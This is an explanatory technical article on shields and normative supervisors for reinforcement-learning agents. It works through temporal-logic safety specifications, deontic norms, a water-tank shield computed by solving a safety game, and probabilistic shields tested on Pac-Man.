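# Shields and normative supervisors for reinforcement-learning agents

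## Background: reinforcement learning, temporal logic and norms

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A shield is a program between the agent and its environment that blocks actions that would break a formal specification, a rule precise enough for a machine to check. Similarly, a normative supervisor uses a theorem prover to identify for the agent which actions comply with legal, ethical or social norms. It must handle exceptions, conflicts between norms, and norms that the agent has already broken.

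Reward training raises the reward an agent can expect over a whole run, but a high expected reward does not rule out any single unsafe action, and shields are meant to address this gap. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues pointed out that learning algorithms which maximise reward do not necessarily guarantee safety, either during learning or afterwards. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described the gap in the same terms. In 2021 Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote down 42 properties of safe behaviour for 31 Atari games, and the best agents then available violated most of them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained on reward alone in a small gridworld with slippery ground and lava reached a reasonable score but kept falling into the lava throughout training.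 In a second gridworld, where an adversary hunts the agent, reward training also failed at the task itself. The agent's score stayed low, and the number of times it was caught kept rising.

### Markov decision processes and Q-values

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

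A robot moves on a grid of three rows and three columns. It starts at the left end of the middle row, the goal is at the right end of that row, and lava fills the bottom row. A step to the right from the centre cell reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and slides the robot into the lava with probability 0.1. Every other move works as intended. The robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −5 for entering the lava, and 0 for any other step. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal or the lava.

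A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Its quality depends on the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, which we set to 0.9. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Under the optimal policy in the grid, stepping right from the centre has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, so stepping right from the start has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65. The detour through the top row takes four steps with no risk of lava, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The optimal policy therefore takes the shorter route, even though the robot ends up in the lava in one run out of ten.

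The training in this example worked correctly. The designer could raise the penalty for entering the lava, and above 9 the slippery step would no longer be optimal. But finding that threshold requires the transition probabilities, which nobody knows in most applications.

An agent without a model of its environment can still estimate Q-values from experience. In Q-learning, the default method of Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the agent corrects its estimate after every move from s to s′:

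Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. To collect experience, the agent also explores by ignoring its estimates and acting at random with a small probability. Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. The robot's first slide into the lava then moves the Q-value of the fatal step from 0 to −2.5. Before that slide, its estimates contained no information about lava, so even a well-chosen reward does not by itself prevent violations during learning.

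### Linear temporal logic

To block an action, a program needs a statement of the rule that does not run through rewards. Most work on shields uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. Each state carries labels, such as *lava* or *goal*, and a run of the MDP yields a sequence of label sets, or trace. LTL adds a handful of operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

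- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q may never come, provided p stays true for ever.

The rule "when the fire alarm sounds, the lift must be standing still one step later" can be written as *G(alarm → X still)*. Here *X still* means that the lift is standing still at the next step, *alarm → X still* applies the rule at a single moment, and *G* extends it to every moment. The rule "keep your seat belt fastened until the aircraft has stopped" has two translations. *Belt U stopped* is false if the aircraft never stops, which no passenger can be blamed for. *Belt W stopped* is the better translation because it requires only that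 the belt stay fastened as long as the aircraft has not stopped.

LTL was originally defined over infinite sequences, while training usually proceeds in episodes that end. The variant LTLf interprets the same operators over finite sequences, where "next" has two versions. If the alarm sounds on the last step, *X still* is false because there is no next step, whereas the "weak next" version is true. On infinite sequences the two versions are equivalent.

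### Safety requirements and the automata that track them

A requirement is a safety requirement if every trace that violates it has a finite initial stretch, called a "bad prefix", that rules out compliance however the trace continues. *G ¬lava* is a safety requirement, and so are both rules above (the second in its weak form). *F goal* is not, because an agent that has wandered for a million steps may still reach the goal at the next one, so on infinite traces a monitor can never report a violation. Designers can often solve this by setting a deadline. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, observe that in many applications one has to say by when something good must happen, not just that it must happen eventually. For example, *goal ∨ X goal ∨ XX goal*, which requires the agent to reach the goal within two steps, is a safety requirement.

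The practical value of the distinction is that a program can translate any safety formula into a finite automaton that reads the trace step by step and tracks whether the rule still holds. Alshiekh and colleagues define such a safety automaton by its states, an initial state, a transition function and a subset of safe states; a trace satisfies the rule if the automaton never leaves the safe states. For the lift, three states suffice:

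| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| clear | no alarm | clear |
| clear | alarm | due |
| due | lift moving | broken |
| due | lift still, no alarm | clear |
| due | lift still, alarm | due |
| broken | anything | broken |

The states "clear" and "due" are both safe, but a moving lift is harmless in "clear" and a violation in "due". The current labels alone therefore do not determine whether a step is allowed, and a monitor has to track the automaton's state as well as the environment's. The automaton does not describe the lift's mechanics, which determine whether a moving lift can brake within one step. Checking this in advance requires a model of the environment and, in the classic construction, solving a game.

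Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety requirement is computationally hard (PSPACE-complete), so it helps to have a fragment of the language in which every formula is safe by its form. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, define it as follows. First push every negation inward until it stands directly before a label; this is negation normal form. The formula belongs to the safety fragment if its only temporal operators are then next, weak next and release, where *q R p* ("release") means that p stays true up to and including the step at which q becomes true, or for ever if q never does. "Always" is the special case in which the release never comes, and p W q is the same as q R (p ∨ q). "Eventually" and the strong "until" are absent. (The paper's abstract swaps "until" and "release" by mistake.)

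The formula must be in normal form before it is checked for F and U, because *¬G p* contains neither but becomes *F ¬p*, an "eventually" formula, when the negation is pushed inward. Cimatti and colleagues prove that every safety requirement expressible in LTL has an equivalent formula in this fragment, which Zhu and colleagues had conjectured. Over finite sequences, the fragment must also exclude the strong next, since it requires the sequence to continue.

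Papers on norms sometimes draw this boundary in the wrong place. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) describes the safety fragment as the formulas that use only X, G and F, which would wrongly include *F goal*. The error does little harm there, because the paper's algorithm starts by forbidding certain combinations of labels at every step, and such formulas are safe on any definition. Neufeld's dissertation defines safety properties as formulas of the form *G(φ)*, but *G(F goal)*, "reach the goal again and again", has that form and no bad prefix. The definition would be correct if φ referred only to the present and the past.

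### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

The rules people live by have more structure than "never do this", and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, provides terms for describing it. In Neufeld's notation, O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q is true. A prohibition of p is an obligation that p be false, written O(¬p | q). A permission is weak if it is only the absence of a prohibition, and strong if it explicitly grants an exception to one, as when a traffic code lets ambulances pass a red light.

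Constitutive norms instead specify that one thing counts as another in a given context. Suppose one norm forbids hospital staff to violate patient privacy, and a second specifies that opening a certain file counts as such a violation. Together the two norms forbid opening the file, though neither does so alone, and they also provide the reason for the ban.

Norms can also conflict. Speeding is against the law, but a driver with a dying child in the car ought to speed. Classical logic handles such conflicts badly because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In a defeasible logic, new premises can remove conclusions: "do not speed" follows from the general rule until the fact about the child is added, and a priority between the two norms determines which one prevails. Conflicts can be indirect, as when someone is due at work and at a birthday party at the same hour. A normative system,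 or norm base, consists of obligations, prohibitions, permissions, constitutive norms and priorities. Defeasible deontic logic represents all of these as rules, some strict, some open to exceptions, and some ("defeaters") that can only block a conclusion.

Obligations also divide into safety and "eventually" kinds. A maintenance obligation, such as wearing a helmet whenever you cycle, applies at every moment its condition is true. An achievement obligation, such as doing the shopping after your spouse has asked you to, must be met at some later point. Neufeld treats only maintenance obligations, for which each step can be checked by itself.

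### Gentle murder

The philosopher James Forrester published a puzzle in 1984 with three premises: Smith ought not to murder Jones; if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently; and Smith murders Jones. The natural conclusion is that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. His duty to be gentle is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when an agent violates a primary obligation.

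In standard deontic logic, the textbook system, this story leads to a contradiction, as Joaquin (2023) explains in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. Smith murders Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. Murdering Jones gently implies murdering him. In the standard system, if one thing implies another and the first is obligatory, so is the second. Smith therefore ought to murder Jones. But he also ought not to murder him, and an axiom of the system rules out conflicting obligations.

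Logicians have not agreed on a remedy. Joaquin rejects the formulation itself, arguing that "ought" applies to imperatives and not to descriptions of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) questions an earlier step, finding it odd that Smith should have a duty to commit a slightly milder crime merely because he will commit an avoidable one. Some logicians therefore apply the secondary obligation only once the violation is settled and the agent can no longer change it. That restriction seems right for a machine that chooses actions. Contrary-to-duty obligations should guide the machine when the violation has already happened or no available action avoids it, but should never license it to commit a violation.

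### Why agents are expected to break norms

The temporal formula *G ¬lava* is true of a trace only if the robot never touches lava on it, but an obligation can hold even when it is violated. For example, that Smith ought not to murder doesn't imply that he won't. Obligations describe how things should be, and a logic in which "p is obligatory" implied "p is true" could not describe a violation. Violations also matter in practice, because an agent can reach a state in which every action breaks some norm, which Neufeld calls normative deadlock, and it must still do something.

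People who write norms expect violations and add obligations for when they occur, such as paying a fine, apologising or using gentler means. A safety automaton has no such provisions. Once it enters the "broken" state it stays there, and all continuations count the same. A norm base still ranks them, so paying the fine after an offence is better than not paying it. Following earlier work by the logician Guido Governatori, Neufeld says that a trace *weakly complies* with a norm base if, for each obligation the agent violates, it fulfils a corresponding contrary-to-duty obligation. A gentle murder weakly complies by that definition. Neufeld therefore separates compensatory cases, in which fulfilling the second obligation makes up for breaking the first, from sub-ideal ones, in which it only avoids a second violation.

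## A water tank controller: computing a shield by solving a game

Hardware engineers often cannot prove that a complex circuit satisfies its specification. Model checking, the standard technique, may not scale to the whole design, and it is impossible when a supplier delivers a component without its source code. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first shields to address this problem. A shield is a small circuit attached to the design, which is left unchanged. It reads the design's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when that output would violate one of a few critical properties, so engineers need to certify only the shield.

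Their main example is a set of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. Earlier methods of enforcing rules on running software halt the program, insert or suppress actions, or delay actions until they are known to be safe. None of these methods works for a traffic light, which must show something at every moment, so the shield has to correct a wrong output immediately, without knowing the next input. The synthesis tool produced a shield for all three properties in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the shield had 41 logic gates and five memory elements.

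After a correction, the lights on the road no longer match the output of the design. Bloem and colleagues therefore track every state the design could be in if its output had been lawful, and they let the shield deviate for at most k consecutive steps. If the design makes a second error within those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer minimizes its corrections.

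Bloem and Bettina Könighofer also helped bring the idea to reinforcement learning, in the paper that Alshiekh and colleagues released as a preprint in 2017 and presented in a shorter version at the AAAI conference in 2018. (*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* relates shields to the wider field of supervisory control theory, which studies how a high-level controller may disable actions of lower-level ones.) A shield can set traffic lights directly, so it can enforce the three properties whatever the traffic does. But a controller that opens and closes a valve affects the water level only indirectly, and if the level could jump anywhere within a second, no valve setting would be safe. The 2017 construction therefore uses an environment abstraction as well as a specification.

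### The tank and its specification

In the running example of Alshiekh and colleagues' paper, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, so the agent has to learn which levels use less energy. The ranges of the flow rates are known. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, nothing flows in when it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out at all times. In one second, the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre with it closed.

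The specification joins four requirements with "and":

- *G(level > 0)*: the tank never runs dry.
- *G(level < 100)*: it never overflows.
- *G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))*: if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps.
- *G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))*: the same for opening.

The last two requirements limit wear on the valve by making it keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

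All four are safety requirements, so a program can translate them into a safety automaton. At each step the automaton reads the agent's action and one of three labels for the level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, or above 99. Besides an error state it has six states, which record how long the valve has kept its setting. They form a cycle:

closed → opening 1 → opening 2 → open → closing 1 → closing 2 → closed

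In "closed" and "open", the agent may keep the setting or change it. In the other four states, it must keep the new setting. Changing it too early leads to the error state, as does a water level outside the permitted range.

The labels are slightly stricter than the formula. Half a litre of water satisfies *level > 0*, but the automaton treats it as an error. The labels and the formula agree for whole litres, which the calculations below use.

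Like the lift's automaton, this one leaves out the mechanics. If the agent opens the valve at 97 litres, the automaton moves to "opening 1", which is a safe state, even though the tank may overflow before the agent is allowed to close the valve again.

### The abstraction

An abstraction is a second safety automaton that reads the same actions and labels and describes what the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues define it through an observer function, which maps each state of the MDP to a label, here the water level. Every run the MDP can produce must keep the automaton in its safe states. The abstraction must therefore allow everything that can occur, though it may also allow behaviour that never does.

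The tank's abstraction has one state for each one-litre band of the level, 100 in total. From the 50-litre band, opening the valve can lead to the bands for 50, 51 or 52 litres, and closing it can lead to 50 or 49. Any other change puts the abstraction in its own error state. The heater, the water temperature and the energy price of each level do not appear, because they make no difference to the specification. Probabilities are missing too. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, write the same tank as an explicit game in which the environment picks an inflow n and an outflow m, and the next level is

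max(0, min(level + n − m, 100)).

The tank simulation draws m from {0, 1} and, when the valve is open, n from {1, 2}, with each value in a set equally likely. A shield computed from this game depends only on which values are possible.

Engineers rarely get a ready-made list of levels like this. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, start from a continuous system with disturbances and abstract it by dividing its state space into grid cells. For each cell and control input, the abstraction must list every cell the system could reach next, from any starting point in the cell and under any disturbance.

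A designer who is unsure of the flow rates can widen their ranges, but widening them too far can make a shield impossible. If the inflow might reach 3 litres a second, the shield only has to leave more room below the top of the tank. If instead the outflow might reach 2 litres a second, it can exceed the inflow even with the valve open. The modelled environment can then drain the tank from any level, so no shield exists.

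### The game

The next step combines the two automata into a safety game. A game state is a pair (q, m), where q is a state of the specification automaton and m a state of the abstraction. The agent picks an action a, the environment replies with a label l, and both automata move:

δ((q, m), a, l) = (δ_spec(q, a, l), δ_model(m, a, l))

The agent wins if the play stays in safe states forever. A state (q, m) is safe if q is a safe state of the specification or m is the error state of the abstraction. The second condition covers moves by the environment that the abstraction rules out. Without it, the environment could win every game by emptying the tank in a single second.

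The tank's 100 levels and six valve states make 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations of the specification into one error state and all departures from the abstraction into one "paradise" state, in which the agent has won for good. These two states bring the total to 602.

The paper's general definition of a game has the environment move first, but in the tank game the agent must move first, because each transition includes the level that results from the agent's action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture by Alechina and Logan that works through the same tank, uses this order. If the environment moved first, the controller could see how the level changes before setting the valve, which no real controller can do.

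### Computing the winning region

The winning region W is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid violations for ever, whatever the modelled environment does. A program can compute it by working backwards from the violations:

1. Start with W as the set of all safe states.
2. Remove a state from W if every action in it has at least one possible reply that leads out of W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.
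4. For each state left in W, list the actions whose possible replies all lead to W.

Corsi and colleagues express step 2 with an operator called the controllable predecessor. For a set S, it returns the states in which some action keeps all possible successors inside S:

CPre(S) = {x : there is an action u with f(x, u) ⊆ S}

Here f(x, u) is the set of states that can follow x under u. Each round replaces W with the part of W that lies in CPre(W). The procedure stops because the game has finitely many states and every round except the last removes at least one.

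The game for a 10-litre tank is small enough to solve by hand. The safe levels are 1 to 9 litres and the valve has six states, so there are 54 pairs of level and valve state. The first round removes every pair in which the agent cannot rule out a violation in the next second. In "opening 1" and "opening 2" the agent has to keep the valve open, so at 8 or 9 litres the level may reach 10. In "closing 1" and "closing 2" it has to keep the valve closed, so at 1 litre the tank may run dry. In "closed" and "open" the agent can always choose the harmless setting, so this round removes none of those pairs.

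| Valve state | Round 1 removes | Round 2 removes | Levels left in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | none | none | 1–9 |
| opening 1 | 8, 9 | 6, 7 | 1–5 |
| opening 2 | 8, 9 | none | 1–7 |
| open | none | none | 1–9 |
| closing 1 | 1 | 2 | 3–9 |
| closing 2 | 1 | none | 2–9 |

The second round removes pairs from which the environment can force play into a pair that the first round removed. For example, it removes "opening 1" at 6 litres because the level can rise to 8 in "opening 2". The third round removes no pairs, so 45 remain.

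Step 4 then gives the permitted actions. Opening a closed valve leads to "opening 1", where only levels up to 5 remain in W. Since the level can rise by 2 in the first second, the agent may open the valve at 3 litres or less. Closing an open valve leads to "closing 1", where the level must be at least 3, so the agent may close it at 4 litres or more.

If the tank holds only 7 litres, the algorithm removes every state. With the valve closed at 1 litre, the agent has no safe action, because leaving the valve closed may empty the tank, and opening it commits the agent to three seconds in which up to 6 litres can flow in, bringing the level to 7. A closed valve at 2 litres is then unsafe too, because the level may drop to 1, and the same reasoning rules out a closed valve at every higher level. The agent would have to keep the valve open forever, and the tank would overflow. An 8-litre tank would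 be just large enough. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that when no safe action exists, the practical solution is to lower the requirements if possible. For the 7-litre tank, cutting the valve hold from three seconds to two would be enough.

### The two thresholds

For the full 100-litre tank, Alshiekh and colleagues report that the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, and that once the valve has opened at a low level, the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Both numbers follow from the three-second valve hold. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the tank gains at most 2 litres per second during the hold, so the level stays at or below 99 litres, but from 94 it could reach 100. If the valve closes at 4 litres, the tank loses at most 1 litre per second during the hold, which leaves at least 1 litre, but from 3 it could run dry.

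The arithmetic covers only the three seconds of the hold. The thresholds are sufficient because the agent can change the valve setting once the hold ends. At 99 litres it can close the valve so that the level cannot rise, and at 1 litre it can open the valve so that the level cannot fall.

The paper shows how the agent can lose from 3 litres. The valve is open and free to change, and the agent closes it. The level drops to 2 litres and then to 1, with one second left before the valve may change again. Both actions then fail, because opening the valve breaks the wear rule and keeping it closed may empty the tank. The agent made its mistake two seconds earlier, when it closed the valve before anything had gone wrong.

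For whole-litre levels from 1 to 99, the algorithm removes only nine of the 594 pairs, the same number as in the 10-litre tank, because all the unsafe pairs are near the two ends of the range. The complete shield fits in a small table.

| Valve state | Must open or stay open | Free choice | Must close or stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 1 | 2–93 | 94–99 |
| open | 1–3 | 4–97 | 98–99 |
| opening 1 and 2 | every level reached | none | none |
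| closing 1 and 2 | none | none | every level reached |

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, and the tank's shield took less than a second. Translating the formula into an automaton can take much longer. Alechina and Logan point out that in the worst case the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the game and the shield grow with it. The four requirements here need only six states. In practice, the size of the abstraction is often the tighter limit, although *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods handle environments with billions of states.

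### Before or after the agent's choice

The same winning region gives two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses and gives it the set of permitted actions. In game state g this set is

pre(g) = {a : δ(g, a, l) ∈ W for every label l}.

A post-posed shield receives the action a that the agent has chosen and passes on

post(g, a) = a, if a ∈ pre(g), and otherwise a fixed action from pre(g).

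When the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, the preemptive shield offers the agent only "close". The post-posed shield lets the agent choose "open" but sends "close" to the valve. Both shields then update their game state with the action that the valve carried out. If the post-posed shield used the agent's choice instead, its record of how long the valve has kept its setting would be wrong.

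A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the agent but requires a learning algorithm that accepts a different set of actions at each step, as versions of some common algorithms do. A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that will not be retrained, and Alshiekh and colleagues observe that the agent needs no information about the shield. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the first safe action on the list and chooses one outside it only if every listed action is unsafe. A later section discusses how the agent should credit an action that the shield has overridden.

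In the tank example, a blocked action has only one alternative. With many actions, the shield may have to choose among several replacements, and the theory does not determine which one to use. Corsi and colleagues choose the permitted input closest to the one the controller proposed. They acknowledge that this gives no guarantee about long-run performance and that finding the best replacement is an open problem.

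### The proofs

A shield is correct if no run that agent, shield and environment produce together violates the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this from the construction of the game, essentially by induction over the steps of the run. The game starts in W, since otherwise no shield could be computed. If the current state is in W, the shield allows only actions for which every possible reply from the environment leads to W, so the next state is also in W. In every state in W, either the specification automaton is in a safe state or the environment has left the abstraction. The definition of an abstraction rules out the second possibility, so the automaton never reaches its error state. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses actions, so it holds for any learning algorithm, from the first random action of training onwards.

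A shield must also never leave the agent without a permitted action. The algorithm ensures this because it stops only when step 2 has removed every state that has no permitted action. So pre(g) is never empty in W, and a post-posed shield always finds a replacement. This guarantee requires solving the full game. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the agent close the valve at 3 litres, and two seconds later there might be no action left to permit.

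The third property, minimal interference, means that a shield blocks an action only if allowing it could make a violation unavoidable under the model. Suppose the shield blocks action a in state g. Then some possible reply leads out of W, and from there the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. The violation comes after finitely many steps because the specification is a safety requirement. The proof constructs an MDP, M′, that chooses with equal probability among all the successors the abstraction permits. Every finite sequence of labels that the abstraction permits has a positive probability in M′, including those that lead to the violation. If the shield allowed a, the specification would therefore fail in M′ with positive probability under every later policy. M′ fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, so it could be the real environment, and a shield computed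 from the abstraction alone has to block a.

While the valve is open, M′ raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 litres with probability 1/3 each. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank overflows with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, and the valve hold keeps the agent from preventing it. In the simulation of Waga and colleagues, a rise of 2 litres has probability 1/4, so the probability of overflow is 1/64. In a real tank whose outflow never falls below half a litre a second, it is zero. The shield blocks the action in all three tanks. Minimal interference thus means that no shield built from the same abstraction could block less and still be safe in every environment the abstraction covers, though some blocked actions may be safe in the environment at hand. This is why shields that accept a small risk, the subject of the next section, need probabilities.

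Corsi and colleagues reach the result more directly. Among all controllers that keep a system safe for ever, exactly one is the most permissive, meaning that it allows every action that any of the others allows. A shield that intervenes as little as possible must allow exactly the same actions as this controller. In a continuous system, however, their algorithm computes the most permissive controller only for the grid. With a finer grid, the controller permits more actions but takes longer to compute.

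### What "correct by construction" covers

Alshiekh and colleagues call the shield a correct-by-construction system. The proof shows that no run violates the formula if the environment stays within the abstraction, but it does not show that the environment will do so.

A pump that sometimes delivers 3 litres a second shows the difference. The shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, the valve hold applies, and three seconds later the level may have reached the rim. The level can also pass 100 litres if a faulty sensor reads 93 when the tank holds 95, even if every other component works as its designers intended. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The formula may also be wrong or incomplete. For instance, the tank's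 specification does not mention temperature, so the shield would let the agent fill the tank with cold water.

The second clause in the definition of a safe state determines what the shield does after the environment departs from the abstraction. Suppose a pipe bursts and the level falls from 50 to 45 litres in one second. The abstraction has no such transition, so the game moves to the paradise state and stays there. Every action in that state counts as winning, so the shield permits everything from then on, including opening the valve at 99 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the agent only needs to work correctly in environments that conform to the abstraction. Alechina and Logan call it a "debatable choice". Solving the game requires the rule, because an environment without limits would always win. But a designer does not have to keep the resulting shield running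 after a departure. Entering the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong, and a sensible system would use it as an alarm and switch to a fallback such as shutting the valve.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) adds a repair step after the alarm. It uses specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which each formula has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, then the system guarantees the following". In one example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the original shield's behaviour is undefined. A monitor detects the violation and pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumption until it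 fits what has happened. If no shield exists under the weaker assumption, the program also weakens the guarantees. The system then computes a new shield.

In the mine this last step is unavoidable, because high water and methane together require opposite pump settings. The repaired shield is again correct by construction, but for a weaker specification than the one the engineers wrote. The method makes the change explicit and readable, which helps anyone who must later judge whether flooding or an explosion was the more acceptable risk.

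Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. They argue that some model is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, because otherwise there is no way to know which actions are permitted. The traffic light example is consistent with this, since that shield needed no model of the cars because two green lights are wrong in every state of the traffic. The tank's model consists of only two ranges of flow rates, far less than the agent would need to plan its energy use.

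The work of Waga and colleagues also supports the reply, although they set out to avoid relying on prior knowledge of the system. Their shield starts with no model and learns an automaton from the agent's experience during training. It significantly reduced the number of undesired events in their experiments, but it can block only what resembles a failure that has already happened. The reply does not address the harder problem of whether anyone can supply a model that covers everything the real environment can do. For a busy road or a crowded warehouse, a worst-case model may leave no safe action at all.

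## Pac-Man and a warehouse: shields that limit the probability of harm

A worst-case shield ignores probabilities, so it would send the robot in the lava gridworld on the detour even if the robot slipped only once in a million steps. If every route to the goal carried such a risk, the shield would never let the robot reach it. The arcade game Pac-Man comes close to this case. The player moves Pac-Man through a maze to eat dots while ghosts chase him, and ghosts that move partly at random can trap him in almost any corridor.

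Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how much a worst-case shield blocks. One of their environments is a grid of 15 cells, some slippery, with a pit to avoid. An agent that pursued reward alone had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit, and the shield permitted only 2% of the agent's choices. That is a severe restriction for an operator who could accept a small chance of harm. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield for such operators. It computes how risky each action is and blocks only those much riskier than the safest one available.

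### A model of the ghosts without the dots

Unlike the tank's shield, a probabilistic shield requires data on how often each event happens, so Jansen and colleagues observe the ghosts in small mazes and count their moves. For each move, they record the ghost's position, its direction, and Pac-Man's rough position relative to it (near or far, north or south, east or west). If a ghost at a certain crossing went north in 30 of the 40 cases in which Pac-Man was nearby to the north, the model gives that move a probability of 0.75. Using rough positions reduces the amount of data needed and allows the same model to be used in other mazes, but it assumes that Pac-Man's exact position makes no difference to the ghost.

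Combining these probabilities with the plan of a maze gives the safety-relevant MDP. Its states record the position of every figure and whose turn it is, but not the remaining dots or the score. The dots do not affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, and each one would double the number of states, since it is either there or eaten. For the classic maze, leaving them out reduces the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

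The shield looks only ten steps ahead because, over unlimited time, the probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man is often 1 whatever he does, which would make all actions look equally bad. Errors in the learned ghost model also accumulate as the horizon grows.

A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a formula is to hold in a model, then works out the risk of each action. It can do so by counting backwards from the horizon. Let V₀(s) be 1 if a ghost has caught Pac-Man in state s and 0 otherwise. For states in which he is still free, the lowest achievable probability of capture within k steps is

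V_k(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In states where a ghost has caught him, V_k stays at 1. The risk of a single action is the same sum for that action, without the minimum. It is therefore the probability of harm if the agent takes this action now and makes the safest possible choices afterwards.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

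The shield permits an action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ best risk,

where the best risk is that of the safest action in the same state and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and the agent wants to take one with a risk of 0.05. With δ = 0.5, the left side is 0.025, which exceeds 0.02, so the shield blocks the action. With δ = 0.25, it is 0.0125, and the action passes. In other words, the shield tolerates risks up to the best risk divided by δ, which is 0.04 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

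The paper's introduction describes the rule differently, as blocking actions that increase the probability of a violation "by more than a threshold δ". If δ were a limit on the difference between two probabilities, a larger δ would make the shield more lenient. The formal definition uses the ratio instead, which is consistent with the paper's statement that a higher δ makes the shield stricter.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action is dangerous. In such a state, a fixed limit of, say, 1% could leave the agent with no permitted action. The relative rule always permits the safest action, so the lowest achievable risks are the same with and without the shield. The model checker can therefore treat each state separately and in parallel.

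However, the ratio gives odd results when the lowest available risk is high or zero. If the lowest risk is 0.4 and δ is 0.5, the shield permits an action with an 80% chance of harm. If the lowest risk is zero, the shield blocks every action with any risk, for every δ above zero. In the lava gridworld, the detour carries no risk, so the probabilistic shield would block the slippery step, as the worst-case shield does.

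### The experiments

In the Pac-Man experiment, the agent earned 10 points for each dot and lost one point per step. It gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 when a ghost caught it. It learned through a simple form of Q-learning that used only three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. Jansen and colleagues trained it for 300 games on each of four mazes, with and without a shield. They do not give a value for δ, and they temporarily loosened the shield when the agent stopped making progress.

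| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

The shield raised the score in every maze. In the largest maze, the agent still won no games, but it must have eaten more than 80 dots in an average game to offset the 500 points it lost at the end.

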